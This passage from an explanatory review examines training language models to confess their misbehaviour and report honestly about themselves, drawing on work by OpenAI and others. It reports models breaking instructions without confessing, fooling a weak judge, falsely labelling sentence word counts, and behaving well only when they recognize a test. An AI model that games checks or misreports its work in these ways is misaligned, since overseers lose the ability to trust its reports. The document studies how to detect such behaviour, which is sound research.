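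In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compare this training to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in and lets it keep the reward it got for the original misbehaviour.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI's model trained to confess broke instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 44% of cases, it failed to confess a tenth of its violations. OpenAI's post gives no matching figure from before the training, so the 4.4% doesn't show how much the training contributed. If a model would have confessed honestly anyway, training may make its confessions more thorough without making them more honest.

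Unlike the other methods in this section, confession training does not need a measured fact. A judge decides whether the confession is accurate, and it can be wrong. OpenAI reasons that a model will usually find it easier to give a true account backed by evidence than to invent a false one that the judge will accept. If so, honesty would be the easier way to raise the score in the two-cost model.

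In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model with a weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to give answers that fooled the judge, and their true accuracy fell. But its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. In a related example, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences with those word counts even though they didn't meet the requirement, then admitted this in its confession. A judge can check that admission by counting the words, but it can't check a claim about why the model took a shortcut in the same way. An invented motive may also be as easy to write as a true one.

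OpenAI presents confessions as a way to expose misbehaviour rather than prevent it, and describes the work as a small proof of concept. Even with separate rewards, training the confessions could still change the answers, because the same parameters produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off while the main model answers, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour.

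### Where measured facts run out

Plunkett and colleagues chose preference weights because they are easy to measure. Researchers can also create the fact that a model is trained to report. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) adds a known vector to a small model's activations during one of ten sentences and trains the model to identify that sentence. The researchers know the correct answer with certainty, but few users will ever need to ask a model this question.

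People are more likely to want to know why a model turned down a loan applicant, or whether it behaved well only because it recognized a test. Developers can check some of these explanations. If a model says that an applicant's postcode played no part, a developer can change the postcode and see whether the decision changes, much as Li and colleagues removed hints. Each check gives the developer another fact to train the model on. But someone has to think of checking the postcode, and a decision may depend on a combination of details that nobody would try. There may also be no single input to change when the question is whether the model was trying to pass a test.

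Developers least need a model's report when they can measure the answer themselves. The method would be most useful if developers could train a model on facts they can measure and then trust its reports about facts they can't. So far, the evidence for this covers only cases similar to those used in training. The preference training carried over to new characters, but the questions kept the same form, with five attributes and a weight for each. Turpin and colleagues describe their new cues as fairly similar to those used in training.

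Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of internal patterns might eventually help with reports that nobody can check, since it does not require understanding their content. But they had to know which models reported accurately before they could show that a high similarity score goes with accurate reports.
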